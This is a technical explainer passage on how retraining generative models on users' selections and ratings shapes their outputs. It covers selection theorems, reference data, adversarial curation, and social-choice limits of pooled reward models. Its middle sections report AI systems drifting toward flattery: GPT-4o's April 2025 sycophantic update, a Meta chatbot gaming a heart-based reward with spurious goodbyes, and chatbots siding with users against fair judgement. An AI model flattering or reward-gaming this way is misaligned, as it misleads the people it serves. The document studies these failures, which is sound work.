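A finite number of samples lowers the ceiling further. Shu and colleagues show that if a model gives a correct answer with probability p, developers need on the order of 1/p samples to shift it reliably toward such answers. Training longer on the samples they already have does not help. If the best pictures are rare, they can also disappear by chance before any user sees them, as happens in the loops without selection.

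Real networks do not copy exactly. One that trains on well-liked pictures may combine their features into something it did not produce before, or it may fit the best pictures poorly and never reach the ceiling. The theorem leaves out both possibilities.

### What reference data guarantees

Suppose now that a fraction α of each round's training data is reference data, and that the loop starts from that same data. The reference data can be real, or it can be the first model's own output, in which case it holds later models near the first one much as the penalty does in RLHF. Ferbach and colleagues proved that from the first retraining onward

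Mₜ ≥ M_ref + α²(1 − α) · [(K − 1)/K] · V_ref / exp r\*

where M_ref and V_ref are the average and variance of exp r in the reference data. Users therefore always end up with a higher average than the reference data would give them, as long as its outputs differ in reward. In the long run the factor α²(1 − α) improves to α(1 − α). This is a floor and not an estimate: it sinks to zero as α does, although the loop raises the reward most when α is small.

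The example shows how loose the floor is. With a large pool and group 1 as the only users, the loop settles at these proportions:

| Reference share α | A | C | B | Average of exp r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 22.6% | 18.5% | 5.15 |
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 6.90 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.39 |

At α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a long-run gain of 0.25, while the actual gain is 1.45. Each kind of picture also keeps at least α times its original share, because the reference data puts that much back in every round. B can therefore never fall below 16.7% when α is 0.5, or 3.3% when α is 0.1. Reference data keeps what users dislike from disappearing, but it lowers the average reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) examines whether the loop always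 settles and how large α must be for that.

The guarantee about distance from the start is more restrictive. If α is greater than 1 − 1/K, then no output's share ever exceeds its reference share by more than the factor

α / [1 − K(1 − α)]

and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference data is at most the logarithm of that factor. The proof uses only the fact that one round of selection can multiply a share by at most K. With a grid of four and α = 0.9, the factor is 1.5, so a style that makes up 10% of the reference data can never exceed 15% of the output. At α = 0.8 the factor is already 4, and at α = 0.75 the guarantee is gone.

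Few platforms would accept a rule that nine tenths of the data must come from outside. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the pool grows, so the distance guarantee never applies in the large-pool limit, where the match with RLHF is exact. The theorem does not cover smaller values of α, but the model does not necessarily drift without limit there. In the example, A starts with a third of the share, so it can at most triple at any α.

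### Clusters, crescents and airplanes

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on problems small enough that they could retrain a model many times. In the simplest, the data were points in a plane that formed eight round clusters. They first trained a diffusion model, the type behind most image generators, on 5,000 points. In each of five rounds, they generated 10,000 points, paired them up, chose a winner from each pair by the Bradley–Terry rule, and trained on the 5,000 winners. The reward was 0 within a distance of 1 from the centre of one chosen cluster and dropped by 10 for each unit of distance beyond that.

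The reward was deliberately flat around the centre so that many points would share the top reward. The theorem therefore predicted that a disc of points would survive instead of a single one, and the model did collapse to that disc. In a second test, the points formed two interlocking crescents, the reward came from a classifier trained to tell them apart, and the model collapsed to the favoured crescent. When real points made up half of each round's data, the outputs stayed stable in both tests and became denser where the reward was high. Those runs used pairs and α = 0.5, while the distance guarantee requires α to be greater than 0.5, which suggests that this condition is stricter than necessary.

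The larger experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The researchers first trained a generator on its 50,000 training images. In each round the generator produced 50,000 pictures, of which 2,500 were selected. A classifier with 92.39% accuracy supplied the reward, so no people took part.

In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane. A picture with a probability of 1 was therefore 148 times as likely to be chosen as one with a probability of 0. Within ten rounds, almost all the generator's pictures showed airplanes. The theorem predicts this result, which is unsurprising because the reward favored airplanes.

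The next experiment is more informative because its reward was not designed to favour any class. The reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever that guess was. Over 20 rounds, the average confidence rose steadily, by at most several hundredths, but the ten classes, which had started out about equal, grew more and more unequal. Three independent runs gave similar results.

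This happens because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information* (2009) gives the general rule for biological selection, which is that the average of any trait changes by its covariance with fitness. Here, a class gains share whenever its members have a higher exp r on average than the rest, even if nobody meant to reward that class. If the classifier were 95% sure of every truck and 90% sure of every cat, the rewards would differ by 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, and trucks would win 68% of their contests with cats. After ten rounds with large pools, the ratio of trucks to cats would have grown about 1,800-fold.

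The same mechanism would operate on a platform that selects with an imperfect reward model, such as LAION's predictor, which scores realistic painting higher. It would turn a small unintended bias in the scores into a large one in the outputs. Ferbach and colleagues consider this the main social risk of their result. They cite Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of rated AI-generated pictures that LAION used to train its predictor. According to the collection's documentation, its raters came mostly from rich Western countries, and the researchers expect a similar bias in JourneyDB.

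When the researchers made two thirds of each round's data real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average confidence rose for a while and then levelled off. The real data thus prevented most of the unintended loss of variety while keeping some of the intended rise in confidence.

They also tracked two common measures of image quality. One compares the whole collection of generated images with the real ones, and it worsened sharply in the runs without real data. The researchers attribute most of this to the lopsided classes, since in the airplane experiment the measure stopped worsening once the share of airplanes stopped growing. The other, precision, measures how realistic the individual pictures are, and it improved in every run. A loop can therefore lose variety while its pictures become more realistic, whereas in the experiments without selection the individual outputs got worse,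 as with the jackrabbits and illegible digits. This fits with *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024), which found that choosing the best of several guesses can prevent the loss of performance that training on generated text otherwise causes in language models.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a different type of generator and kept half of the 50,000 images in each round. Their reward ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes at the top. The share of airplanes grew from round to round, and image quality did not fall noticeably. The same happened with a collection of images in 100 classes. The drift toward the rewarded class therefore occurs with more than one generator and more than one way of filtering.

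All of these selections came from formulas and classifiers that followed the choice rule exactly, so the experiments cannot show that people on a real service choose this way. They do confirm that neural networks trained imperfectly on finite samples behave much as the theorem predicts. The experiments were also small. Running 20 rounds with these tiny pictures took about 22 hours on one powerful graphics processor, and repeating the work with a commercial image generator would be expensive.

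### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that everyone who selects is trying to pick what users like. Wei and Zhang worked out what happens when some are not. They imagined a company that pays people to make bad picks on a rival's service. If a fraction φ of the picks follows a hostile reward s instead of r, the large-pool update becomes a weighted mixture:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − φ) · exp r(x) / (average of exp r) + φ · exp s(x) / (average of exp s)]

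The average of exp r still rises if the covariance between exp r and exp s over the model's outputs is positive or zero. Users who click at random have a constant s, which makes the covariance zero, so they slow the improvement without reversing it. If the covariance is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise, and it can fall or swing back and forth.

In Wei and Zhang's experiments, a targeted attack on 20% of the comparisons was enough to make the generator produce mostly the classes that users liked least. The effect was visible after one round. Honest selection gave an average reward of 6.36, and the most effective attack brought it down to 5.47. An equal mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attack cancelled the whole benefit of users' choices. Adding real data pulled the outputs back toward the mix in that data, but did not restore the outputs users wanted. Wei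 and Zhang assumed that the attackers knew users' preferences well from running their own service with the same kind of users, so ordinary spam would do less harm.

The theorem also assumes that one reward function describes all users and never changes. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that collapse is avoidable under certain conditions when several reward functions are used for selection, and Wei and colleagues allow users' tastes to change with the model's outputs. Finally, the theorem considers a single model in isolation. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* finds that when models train on one another's outputs, curation can make a model serve its users worse.

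The hardest assumption to check is that r reflects what users want. The theorem defines r as whatever explains their picks, so a model that maximises r serves users by definition. The mathematics would be the same if people enlarged pictures to repair the hands, or clicked on whatever was most striking at thumbnail size. The loop would then select the pictures most in need of repair, or the most striking thumbnails, and discard the rest just as thoroughly.

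## Spring 2025: recorded choices that are not what users want

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users. The company had just added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI concluded that the update had made the product worse. Under the theorem's definition of reward, it would still count as an improvement, because the users who tried it seemed to approve.

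### Thumbs in the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The process resembled RLHF but used several reward signals instead of one. These signals reflected, among other things, whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used fresher data and changed the model's memory of past conversations.

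Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A small shift in weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 lower overall. With 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 higher. If the RLHF penalty β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.02 in the first case and by 7.4 in the second. OpenAI's accounts include neither the real weights nor a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much the ratings contributed is the company's estimate.

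The checks before release mostly looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a live comparison between versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and decided to trust the users. Its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These were nearly the same signals the model had been trained on, so the tests could show that the training had worked but not that it had used the right signals.

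The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Its second account added changes to the release process: behaviour problems could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, pre-release tests would include sycophancy, and expert testers' judgement would count for more. These changes put human judgement between the recorded signal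 and the next model, a step missing from the basic retraining loop.

### A heart button and too many goodbyes

OpenAI changed several things at once, whereas in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' reactions.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message and leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with users returning. If the share of hearted messages on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. These correlations would also appear if users who already enjoyed the chatbot both gave more positive feedback and returned more often.

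Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them hearted, to predict the chance of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version produced in live tests. The model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely heart a refusal.

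To train the chat model, the researchers repeatedly drew four answers to a prompt and trained on the best one, with the usual RLHF penalty. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The researchers then tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
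| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The strongest version raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. The smaller gain is less certain and could be anywhere from just under 1% to 19%. Answers became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned that goodbyes lead to hearts, although in many cases the end of a pleasant conversation had led to both. The version with the largest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

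The penalty and the other rewards limited this effect, but a plain retraining loop has neither. If each new model trained only on hearted messages, and goodbyes kept their twofold advantage, the odds of a goodbye would double every round, and its probability would rise from 0.72% to 88% after ten rounds. In practice users would probably stop rewarding goodbyes that made no sense, but by then the model would already have changed.

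The trade looks acceptable at the smaller weight, and Han and colleagues considered it a healthy balance. Their comparison shows that the same signal can be useful at one weight and harmful at three times that weight, but it cannot establish whether the extra hearts left users better off.

### People prefer the answer that agrees with them

Three studies from 2026 compared how people rate an answer with how it affects them. They use the term sycophancy broadly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) limits the term to endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, but personal advice often has no fact to check.

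In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common such agreement is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

They then ran experiments with 2,405 people. Some imagined themselves in such a dispute and read one reply, and 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In the live chats, people who got agreeing replies rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who got critical ones, and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the quality of agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return. Because the comparison replies were critical,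 part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, closed this gap by adding a neutral chatbot. In their study, 500 people talked to flattering, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that its advice was the most objective. Flattery would grow from a third of the output to 87% in three rounds if such choices decided what each new model trained on. This assumes large pools, no reference data and equal popularity for the other two styles.

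In a separate trial, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with the flattering version found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral version, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and participants did not spend less time with others. Even so, a platform with only the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which chatbot was better for the participants.

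Ratings from a real service show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones in all three categories received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

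The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had drafted. The share was above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. So ratings reflect harm only when people notice it before they rate. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

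Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. A loop that rewards them would produce this increase, but so would a change in who leaves ratings or in what people are willing to confide.

A reward model trained on more careful judgements did not favour harmfully deferential answers as users did. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model answer 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference, then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each. Choosing from more responses barely changed how often harmful deference occurred. Repeated training with such a reward model would not make these answers more common, as training on raw user ratings might, but it would not remove them either.

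### How much false selection a loop can absorb

All these studies compare two rewards for the same answer, one for how good it feels at the time and one for how well it serves the person. Wei and Zhang's equation shows how mixing two rewards affects the loop when a fraction φ of the picks follows a reward s instead of the users' own reward r. They had malicious users in mind, but the equation does not depend on motive, so it also applies when one person picks sometimes on impulse and sometimes after reflection.

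Write M and V for the average and variance of exp r over the model's outputs, N for the average of exp s, and C for the covariance of exp r and exp s. The covariance is positive if outputs that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Multiplying the large-pool update by exp r and averaging gives

change in M per round = (1 − φ) · V / M + φ · C / N

The first term is the gain from genuine picks and is never negative, so M cannot fall unless C is negative, however many picks are false. If C is negative, M falls only when the second term outweighs the first. Wei and Zhang state this as bounds for pools of any size. Their printed lower bound is too high when C is positive, and fails even if s and r are identical, but for large pools the exact formula confirms their conclusion about the sign.

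The covariance depends on what the model currently produces, so it can change sign while everyone's tastes stay fixed. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer. Poor answers have reward 0 on both scales. Candid answers have r = 2 and s = 1, and flattering answers have r = 1 and s = 2. Half the answers are poor at first, and every pick follows s:

| Rounds completed | Poor | Candid | Flattering | Average of exp s | Average of exp r |
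|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 61.0% | 5.28 | 3.48 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 11.5% | 85.3% | 6.65 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 94.8% | 7.14 | 2.93 |

The first round helps users because answers differ mainly in quality, and both rewards are higher for better answers. The covariance is +1.38. After that round few poor answers remain, so answers differ mainly in whether they are candid or flattering, and the covariance is −1.48. From then on users are worse off with each round, while the recorded signal keeps improving. This would explain how OpenAI could find thumbs ratings useful in general and still be misled by them. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but as a model improves, the ratings depend more on tone.

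When only some of the picks follow s, poor answers still disappear, but the balance between candid and flattering answers depends on how many picks do. If fewer than 27% follow s, candid answers take over completely, even though the covariance has turned negative. At 40%, the loop settles at 72% candid and 28% flattering. Above 73%, flattery takes over. Candid answers can therefore survive a lot of impulsive or hostile selection, provided that the false reward is no stronger than the genuine one. If flattery were more exciting than candour is useful, fewer false picks would have the same effect.

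### What reference data repairs

Reference data limits drift but does not correct its direction. In each round, the new average of exp r is a mixture of the reference data's average, M_ref, and the average after selection. Once the loop has settled, these balance at

M = M_ref + [(1 − α)/α] · (change in M from one round of selection)

where α is the reference share. If selection improves the outputs, the model ends up above the reference data, and if selection makes them worse, it ends up below. More reference data shrinks the difference in both cases. When selection does harm, the safest choice is α = 1, which means ignoring users' choices altogether. Wei and Zhang reach a similar conclusion through a bound.

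In the example where every pick follows s and the reference data is the starting mixture, the loop settles at 2.80 when α = 0.1, below the starting value of 3.03. When α = 0.5, it settles at 3.05, almost where it began. Giving only candid answers would score 7.39. Reference data can undo most of the damage, but it gives the model no information about users' preference for candour unless it contains more candid answers.

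Wei and Zhang's experiments are consistent with this, since adding real images did not bring back the classes users preferred. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the comparisons at random, the average reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, and the results varied a lot between runs. Targeted corruption was much more harmful, and all five methods they tried for choosing the targets did similar damage in one round.

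The rewards in these experiments came from a fixed ranking of image classes, so the researchers always knew what users "really" wanted. A platform doesn't know this, which limits its defences. Wei and Zhang point out that a filter for unusual picks may also remove the genuine preferences of a minority. The filter would do little against ordinary impulsive picks, because those are not unusual.

### Would longer-term signals solve the problem?

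OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Meta's researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a perspective paper by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, points out that recommender systems have already tried this approach. Platforms that had maximised clicks moved to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people stayed or came back. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who gains little comes back just as reliably as one who gains a lot.

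The chatbot studies partly support this objection. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral chatbot. Averaging ratings over three weeks instead of one day would have favoured flattery even more. A longer horizon should help where people come to regret what they did, as with the messages that Claude users wished they hadn't sent, but it helps much less where people never discover that a belief is false.

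A platform would have to measure something other than users' satisfaction with the platform, such as how they get on with their friends. Denton and colleagues see two practical obstacles: diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and it is difficult to trace a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of a model. Both are serious problems for training, which needs a score for each answer, but they matter less for deciding whether to release a model, which needs only one comparison between two versions. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction takes about 400 people per version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a three-week randomised trial before each would have been feasible. These trials would also have avoided the weakness of the April A/B test by measuring something the model had not been trained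 on.

The harder objection is about who decides what counts as a good outcome. Putting users' friendships ahead of their satisfaction with the chatbot means overruling what they say they like. Denton and colleagues accept that this raises a question of paternalism, since ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures. Letting users choose a personality, as OpenAI promised, avoids that question, but when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people such a choice, more than half took the flattering one. A model trained on everyone's choices together would also flatter the 45% who did not.

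## 2023 to 2026: what one reward model loses when users differ

A model trained on everyone's choices gives all its users the same thing, even when they disagree about flattery, answer length or picture style. Developers usually train it with a pooled reward model, which assigns each output a single score that may match nobody's preferences.

### A score that counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context. This is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the identity of the person choosing or a passing impulse. They proved that, with hidden context, a pooled reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

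The proof is short if every pair of outputs comes up equally often and the data is unlimited. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, counting all users, and let r̂(x) be the fitted reward. The fit is best when, for every output x,

sum of p(x, y) over all y = sum of 1 / [1 + exp(r̂(y) − r̂(x))] over all y

The left side is the number of wins x had, and the right side is the number the model predicts. The right side rises with r̂(x), so an output with more wins must get a higher score.

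A count of wins says little about how much each user cared. Suppose that 60% of users prefer X to Y by 0.3, that 40% prefer Y to X by 1, and that choice sharpness τ is 10. Then

share of comparisons won by X = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.57

average gain from having Y instead = 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22

The pooled model scores X higher, although Y would give users 0.22 more on average. The minority's preference is more than three times as strong as the majority's, but an option with an advantage of 0.3 already wins 95% of the time, so a larger advantage can hardly raise its win rate. If users chose less consistently (a lower τ), Y could score higher. At τ = 1, X wins only 45% of comparisons, and Y stays ahead until τ reaches about 5.3. Random variation in people's choices therefore helps the model distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

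Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling users' feedback ranks outputs by average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same random pattern for every output, apart from some unusual distributions. Pooling can distort the ranking when disagreement is concentrated on particular outputs. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need it. The researchers also point out that counting strong preferences in full can be dangerous, because it gives power to whoever has the most extreme ones.

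Borda count also rewards compromise and exaggeration. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers P, Q, R, that the other 40% rank them Q, P, R, and that everyone always picks the answer they rank higher. P wins 80% of its comparisons on average and Q wins 70%, so P comes first. If the 40% pretend to like P least, P drops to 60% and Q wins. Q would also win if that were their honest ranking, because nobody ranks it last, even though P would beat each rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), developers can reweight the comparisons so that the reward model follows the majority on every pair. That would put P first, but it would not help with X and Y, where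 the majority choice is the worse one on average.

### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. Each user in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses between two outputs by the Bradley–Terry rule, with the same τ for everyone. The number of comparisons is unlimited. The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all possible populations of users, of

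(highest average utility that any permitted model could deliver) / (average utility that the trained model delivers)

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users could get as little as a fifth of what was possible.

If the majority in the X and Y case values X at 0.3 and Y at 0, and the minority values X at 0 and Y at 1, then X is worth 0.18 on average and Y is worth 0.40. A model that produces only X falls short of one that produces only Y by a factor of 2.2. If the majority instead values X at 1 and Y at 0.7, everyone makes the same choices, but the factor is only 1.4. Distortion depends on where zero lies on each user's scale, which can't be inferred from their choices. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing the guarantees of different methods than for estimating the harm on a particular service.

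Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes a single comparison. Gölz and colleagues proved this with a population whose choices don't indicate which output is best. In a version with τ = 10, 4.8% of users value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. The other 95.2% value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. When the special output is compared with any other, the minority pick it almost every time and the majority pick it 47.5% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also a tie. All outputs therefore look the same to the developer, although the special one is worth five times as much on average as any other. With many outputs, the developer has almost no chance of guessing which one it is.

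The factor of five comes from the curve that turns utilities into choices. A preference of 1 is a hundred times as strong as a preference of 0.01, but it shifts the probability of a choice only about twenty times as far. For any τ, the best guarantee that a method can offer is

D(τ) = (τ/4) / (s − 1/2)

where s = 1 / [1 + exp(−τ)] is the probability that a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0.

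One method achieves this guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback does without scores and sets two copies of a model against each other. A copy gains whenever a random user prefers its output to the other's, and training aims for an equilibrium, where neither copy could gain by changing. Because the game is symmetrical, a model at equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the best possible model. Gölz and colleagues also showed that, for any model and any rival,

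share of wins − 1/2 ≤ (τ/4) · (model's average utility) − (s − 1/2) · (rival's average utility)

For the equilibrium model, the left side is at least zero, so the best rival's average utility is at most D(τ) times the equilibrium model's.

They proved a weaker guarantee for pooled reward models, with a limit of D(τ) squared. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved a limit of twice D(τ) for Borda count, which is lower when D(τ) is above 2. The table uses the lower limit.

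| Choice sharpness τ | Chance of picking the worst output over the best | Distortion of Nash learning, the best possible | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 10.0 |

The limit is nearly exact for sharp choices, since Gölz and colleagues found populations where a pooled model's distortion is close to τ. Nash learning therefore roughly halves the worst case. It doesn't help in the X and Y case, where it also produces only X because X wins most comparisons.

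A rule that gives raters no reason to lie is not a better option either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of such a rule, which picks a user at random and delivers that user's favourite output. Alipour and Goyal proved that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of outputs, since each user's favourite may be worthless to everyone else.

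### What the limit on distance adds

The guarantee for pooled reward models holds only if the trained model can move any distance from the starting model. RLHF normally penalises this distance. Gölz and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and proved that every result of the penalised method is also the best result under some limit. With a limit, the distortion of a pooled reward model can grow exponentially with τ, while the distortion of Nash learning stays at D(τ).

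A small example based on their proof shows how this happens. Take three pictures, one excellent, one passable and one niche, with τ = 10. Out of every 2,000 users, 1,999 value the excellent picture at 1, the passable one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0. The remaining user values the niche picture at 1 and the others at 0. The excellent picture appears in the comparison data 3,000 times as often as either of the others, so the reward model scores the other two mostly by how often they beat it. The passable picture beats it in 0.037% of their comparisons. The niche picture beats it in 0.055%, because of the one user who values it, and so gets a higher score than the passable one.

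This would not matter if the model could learn to produce the excellent picture, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never produces that picture, the limit prevents the model from learning to, and training can only shift outputs between the other two. It shifts them to the niche picture, which is worth 0.0005 on average, while the other is worth 0.1, or 200 times as much.

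The example depends on comparison data that differs greatly from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match, as they would if a platform trained only on comparisons of its current model's outputs. Many developers use older comparisons or comparisons of other companies' outputs, so a mismatch is realistic, though one this extreme is not. If the selection of output pairs is also skewed, the distortion of a pooled reward model has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

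### Learning more from each user

Better data could reduce the loss. If a user compares the same two outputs many times, how often they pick each one shows how strong their preference is. But most users vote too rarely for this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a Chatbot Arena dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A user who prefers one answer by a full point at τ = 1 picks it 73% of the time, so even with three votes on the same pair, the majority would favor the answer they like less 18% of the time. Comparing more outputs at once also helps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more outputs, not just pairwise choices.

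Another possibility is to ask one member of each type of user about the same pair and keep only the unanimous answers. The probability that everyone picks Y is the product of their individual probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the odds of a unanimous vote for Y over a unanimous vote for X are therefore

exp(sum of users' rewards for Y − sum of users' rewards for X)

Unanimous votes thus behave like the choices of one person whose reward is the sum of everyone's. With three users from the majority and two from the minority in the earlier case, unanimous votes favour Y, the right answer, by about 60,000 to 1, but only one comparison in about 9,400 is unanimous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with more than three types of user, any training loss of this kind that reliably finds the best model must discard the comparisons on which raters disagree.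 This is a more principled reason for a filter than treating disagreement as error, but it requires every comparison to include raters of every type, which a random panel does not guarantee.

### Four kinds of remedy

The earlier example of three kinds of picture, A, B and C, shows what each remedy aims for. Group 1, with 70% of users, assigns A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and 1, and group 2 assigns them 0, 2 and 1. A wins 65% of comparisons with B and 59% with C, so pooled training without a limit on distance leads to a model that produces only A.

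| Method | What the model produces | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, or Nash learning | A | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Protecting the worst-off group | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A model per group, or per user | A for group 1, B for group 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One varied model, with four pictures to pick from | A and B equally often | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

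Pooling picks the single kind of picture with the highest average reward here, so its distortion for this population is 1, but group 2 gets nothing it values. A high average can hide the neglect of a minority, and this problem is separate from the effects of repeating pooling over many rounds.

### A model for each group

The most direct remedy is to group users by their choices and fit a reward model to each group. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call preference-aware RLHF, on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones, and they followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time. A clustering program, which was not given the true groups, sorted the raters by the answers they had preferred. The researchers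 then trained a simple reward model for each cluster.

| Simulated group | Pooled reward model | One reward model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best served by the pooled model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Worst served | 40.3% | 73.1% |

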